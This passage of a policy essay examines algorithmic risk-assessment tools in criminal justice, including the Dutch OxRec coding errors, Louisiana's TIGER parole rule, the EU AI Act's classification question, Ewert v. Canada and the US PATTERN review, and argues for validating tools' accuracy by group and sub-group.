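or about 7.5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is probably real. For one judge with a tenth as many cases, the margin is about 24 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. A county can therefore audit its courts as a whole much more reliably than it can audit one judge. It also needs to compare judges with one another, since the rural and city judges in the earlier example would each pass an audit of their own cases.

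A binding rule prevents unequal overrides. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people without bail after arrests for low-level offences. The programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while new arrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Many people would accept that trade-off for a group with little risk of serious crime.

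A binding rule would also prevent good overrides. It would stop a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city from improving on the tool, and if it covered detention as well as release, it would have forced Dane County's commissioners to set cash bail more often. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the best policy may depend on how skilled the judges are. But letting only the best judges override the tool would create a new inequality, because a defendant with unusual circumstances could get an override only if assigned to one of those judges.

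A county could avoid some of these problems by making the tool's recommendations binding only when they are for release. Judges could still be more lenient than the tool, and nobody would face cash bail because of a score alone. In Utah, such a rule would have reversed the decision in 46 percent of the cases where judges saw the assessment. Nobody knows how many of those defendants would have missed court or committed a crime, so it would make sense to start with the lowest scores and measure the results before going further. An exception for dangers the score cannot reflect, such as a threat against a witness, would be reasonable if the judge had to record the evidence for it. Otherwise, judges could use the exception as freely as Kentucky's judges used "flight risk".

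## What courts, legislatures and inspectors have required of tools in use

A 2024 Louisiana law allows the parole board to consider only prisoners whom a tool called TIGER rates as low risk. A low-risk rating does not guarantee release. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) write in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the governor has "largely ceded the parole board's power to an algorithm". They cite a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the state's wider cuts to parole will double its prison population by 2034.

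TIGER relies on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as work history before prison, age at first arrest and earlier convictions. ProPublica reported in 2025 on a nearly blind 70-year-old man who lost his chance of parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Prisoners with the same recorded facts get the same result, so the law meets the simplest standard of equal treatment. But if one has spent 20 years learning a trade and another has spent 20 years assaulting staff, they are not similarly situated when the question is whether someone is safe to release now. By contrast, more than half of RisCanvi's predictors can improve during a sentence.

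### Swapped formulas in the Netherlands

For years, Dutch judges and prosecutors received risk scores that were wrong, though they decide for themselves how much weight to give a score. In February 2026 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report on the tools of the country's probation service. The service began using the most important of these tools, OxRec, in 2018 and applied it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

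An officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about a suspect or offender, and OxRec estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, in the government's Algorithm Register, lists the thresholds. For any new offence within two years, a chance below 30 percent is low, 30 to 49 percent is medium, and 50 percent or more is high. For a violent offence, medium starts at 10 percent and high at 30 percent.

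The inspectorate found three faults in the software, all present since 2018. First, the software swapped two formulas, using the one for prisoners on everyone else and the other on prisoners, so it underestimated the risk posed by prisoners and overestimated the risk posed by other people. Second, it treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had never been detained, but because the formulas were swapped, these people happened to get the right one. Third, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores too low.

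To estimate the damage, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the software and compared the output with the results the developers intended. The comparison also covered two predictors that the Dutch version leaves out.

| Category given by OxRec | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

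The estimated risk of any new offence was too low in 75 percent of cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. It was too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), described the 21 percent of wrong categories as "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". However, the inspectorate did not check how often the faults changed a real person's category, and that share could be higher or lower. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the inspectorate measured how often the software departed from the intended formula, not how often its forecasts were wrong. A correctly programmed OxRec would also make many wrong forecasts.

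Throughout these years, OxRec gave any two people with the same 13 answers the same percentage, whichever officer filled in the form. But the swap could put people with very different risks in the same category. Suppose the intended formula gives a prisoner a 52 percent chance of a new offence and a man on probation a 27 percent chance. If the swap moves each score by 5 points, the prisoner gets 47 percent and the man on probation gets 32 percent. Both are then rated medium risk, although the prisoner should be rated high and the man on probation low.

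Officers were supposed to compare OxRec's result with their own judgement, but the faults went unnoticed for about seven years. Officers often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend, and the software does not show them which answers raised a score most. They see OxRec's result immediately before they enter their final assessment. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their final assessments agreed with OxRec in 78 percent of cases, although nobody knows how often they would have agreed if officers had not seen its result first.

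### Swedish weights for Dutch offenders

Even if the software had been correct, it would have applied weights that OxRec's developers estimated from the records of Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service uses these weights for prisoners, convicted people who are not in prison, and suspects. When the developers tested the tool on Dutch records, it overestimated risk, so they lowered everyone's scores in the same way.

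That correction can make the average score accurate while leaving some groups' scores too high and others' too low. It also doesn't improve how well the tool distinguishes higher-risk people from lower-risk people, because lowering everyone's score leaves their order unchanged. The AUC, which measures this, was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

The Dutch definitions also differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 predictors. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children, so a full-time parent gets a weight that the developers calculated for people with paid jobs.

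The original tool also asked about migration background, which the Dutch service removed because using it would have violated the constitution's ban on discrimination. About 31 percent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background, so the Dutch version gives everyone 31 percent of the weight that the original gave to migrants. The inspectorate says that this causes errors for individuals and that the service should have retrained the tool without the predictor.

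Retraining also has a drawback, because a model trained without a trait can shift some of the trait's effect onto other predictors, as Yang and Dobbie's example showed for race. In OxRec, neighbourhood and income might take over part of the weight of migration background. The Dutch method avoids this by giving everyone the same share of the original weight, so on this point it is easier to defend than the inspectorate suggests.

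The other omission is harder to justify. OxRec treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, even people the officer knows have psychosis, so those people score lower than the developers intended. An officer can correct for this in the final assessment, but only if they know that the tool leaves out mental illness.

### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. Dekker (2020), then minister for legal protection, replied that the score selects people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity. His reply does not answer the objection, because a measure of poverty can also distinguish between ethnic groups.

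The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts these predictors in a risk profile only under strict conditions, and an agency must show, among other things, that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. The inspectorate found that the probation service had not met these conditions and concluded that OxRec's use of the two predictors was prohibited.

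The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the estimated risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Such a small effect limits the possible discrimination, but it also makes the predictor hard to justify, because a score that barely changes the forecasts is unlikely to improve them much. Nobody has measured the effect of removing income.

A written exchange from March 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), raised the opposite concern. Coenradie, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked whether the service's estimates could become less realistic if it dropped predictors that are statistically linked to reoffending. Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, agreed that this risk exists but would not say how much accuracy the tool might lose. He promised to remove predictors only if they led to unjustified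 distinctions.

Coenradie and the human rights institute are both right that dropping a useful predictor can reduce accuracy. But Coenradie's questions imply that a predictor should stay unless someone shows that it discriminates, whereas the institute expects the agency to justify it first. The institute's rule is better here because the service has the records and can test each predictor by building the tool with and without it, which a person who receives a high score cannot do.

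### The pause

The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At its usual rate, it would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause.

The Dutch justice ministry explained the pause to parliament in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers would continue to assess nine areas of a person's life, including housing, money and drug use, and colleagues would check their conclusions. The ministry said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether the faults had changed any advice, let alone a court's decision. Jessica Westerik, the probation service's director, told Dutch television that she could not rule out that OxRec had led to early releases or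 longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

The pause also weakens equal treatment, because two officers may now rate the same person differently. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wants to bring OxRec back after the improvements, partly for consistency, and promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. The Algorithm Register has listed the tool as "in development" since February, and the service is repeating the tool's validation on Dutch data. That validation matters more than the software repair, because a consistent tool is worth restoring only if its forecasts are reliable for the people it would now assess.

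### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Tools that assess the risk of reoffending are allowed if they support a human assessment, but the Act classes them as high-risk. Their developers and users must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of data, keep records, and ensure accuracy and human oversight.

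The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system rather than a banned one because an officer makes the final assessment. This classification depends heavily on the officer's independence, since an officer who simply copied the score would not really be making an assessment. A rule like Louisiana's, under which the score alone prevents a hearing, would be even harder to reconcile with the ban if the tool counted as AI.

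Whether OxRec counts as AI is disputed. The probation service argued that it does not, because it stops learning once it is in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that the EU AI Act does not require continuous learning. But the Act requires a system to infer how to produce its results, a condition meant to exclude ordinary software. OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. They chose the predictors and the form of the equation themselves, and the method estimated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, could identify young people with many convictions as a separate risk group without its developers specifying one.

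That difference seems to favour the probation service, but the line is not clear. Bijlsma and colleagues note that the simple method behind many spam filters also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, yet people generally call it machine learning. They find the inspectorate's case for treating OxRec as AI persuasive at first sight, but warn that the same reasoning could bring much of ordinary statistics under the Act.

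The inspectorate decided differently about Static-99R, one of three points scales that the probation service uses for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. It reasoned that the scale does not infer anything, because people devised the scoring rules. On that reading, Burgess's parole scale of 1928 would also fall outside the Act. An agency could avoid the Act's duties by setting a tool's weights by hand, even if this made the forecasts worse.

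Points scales such as Static-99R need checks as much as OxRec does. A man is rated high-risk on Static-99R if his chance of reoffending is at least 19.6 percent, but on OxRec the chance must be at least 50 percent for any offence or 30 percent for a violent one. Officers who use Static-99R see the points for each answer and the resulting label, but no percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both tools.

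Most of the Act's duties begin to apply to OxRec on 2 August 2030, because public authorities get extra time for systems already in use. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for new high-risk systems, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it. Dutch anti-discrimination and privacy law already applies, so the probation service cannot wait until 2030 to deal with the contested predictors.

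### Checking accuracy by group in North America

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court considered the more basic duty to find out whether a tool works for the people it is used on. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was Static-99, the predecessor of the Dutch scale. He argued that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous prisoners.

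Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. In Ewert's case, a majority of the Court held that the service had broken this law, because it had known for years about the concern that its tools might work differently for Indigenous people and had not investigated it. The Court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. But it said the service had to research the concern if it wished to keep using the tools.

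This is a stronger remedy than the one in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court responded to a lack of local validation by requiring a warning. A judge who reads the warning learns that a score may be unreliable, but not by how much or for whom. Research can establish both, and the agency that relies on the tool is better placed to do it than a prisoner.

In 2022, after the ruling, Canada's Auditor General found that disproportionate numbers of Indigenous and Black prisoners were still entering maximum security. The audit attributed this both to the prison service's security rating scale and to frequent overrides by staff. Unequal placement does not prove that the scale is inaccurate, since the groups' risks may differ. To test its accuracy, the service would have to compare how prisoners from different groups with the same rating later behave.

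The US Congress, in the First Step Act of 2018, required the Justice Department to review its tool for federal prisoners every year and compare reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners" of different demographic groups. The department must also make sure the tool takes account of facts that can change in prison, which Louisiana does not require of TIGER.

The federal tool, PATTERN, sorts prisoners into four risk levels and scores men and women on separate scales. Eligible prisoners in the two lowest levels can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. In January 2020 the Justice Department removed two predictors, one of them age at first conviction, to try to reduce racial disparities.

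The US Department of Justice's December 2021 review found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with White prisoners. National Public Radio reported that scoring errors had also put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category. The department introduced a corrected version in 2022. As with OxRec, there were errors in both the calculation and the evidence behind it. Regular checks revealed them within about two years, whereas the Dutch service had no such checks.

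### Michigan's unexplained 30 percent

Michigan's prison department planned to start testing a new classification system in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The system will help set prisoners' security levels, which determine how freely they can move and which education and training programs they can join. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the department expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but that the department has not explained the figure.

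The claimed 30 percent improvement could mean several things. If the old system is right about 60 of every 100 prisoners, 30 percent more correct predictions would make it right about 78, while 30 percent fewer errors would make it right about 72. If only 10 in 100 prisoners become violent, a system that predicts no violence for anyone is already right about 90. No system can make 30 percent more correct predictions than that, but one could still identify more of the 10 who become violent.

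The new system will use data that the department updates continuously, so a prisoner's recent conduct can affect the result. This improves on fixed predictors if conduct is comparable between prisoners. But a man in a high-security unit has fewer chances to attack anyone than a man who moves about freely, so the same clean record may not indicate the same risk. Cartwright notes that the department has not said which facts the system will use, whether staff can override it or how anyone will check it for bias. The state says it will evaluate the pilot before expanding it. It should publish results for prisoners who started at the same security level, or it may mistake the effect of confinement for a difference in risk.

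### How a sub-group guarantee would go further

Courts, legislatures and inspectors have mostly asked for validation by group, openness about how a tool works, and a final decision by a human. A tool can pass validation for a group and still be inaccurate for sub-groups within it. For example, a scale could be accurate for Indigenous prisoners as a whole but overestimate the risk of young Indigenous men with few convictions and underestimate that of older Indigenous men with many.

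OxRec cannot meet the stronger standard. Even if each of its 13 questions had only two possible answers, there would be 8,192 combinations of answers, and a year's 43,500 assessments would average about five people per combination. Checking coverage to within 3 percentage points requires 384 people per combination, which would take 72 years to collect at that rate.

The service could have found the swapped formulas with a much coarser check, by comparing forecasts with new offences separately for prisoners and for the other people it assessed. An average over everyone could have hidden much of the error, because the swap moved the two groups' scores in opposite directions. With about 1,500 people in each group, the margin of error would have been roughly 2.5 points, small enough to detect an average error of 5. The service assessed that many people within a few months and would then have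 had to wait two years for the outcomes.

Reliability figures for smaller groups would also make human oversight more useful. The inspectorate wants officers to recognise the people for whom OxRec is less reliable, but officers cannot identify them from the formula or a general warning. They need to know how often forecasts have been right for similar people. A service could publish such figures for the largest of these groups and tell officers when a person belongs to a group too small for its reliability to be measured.
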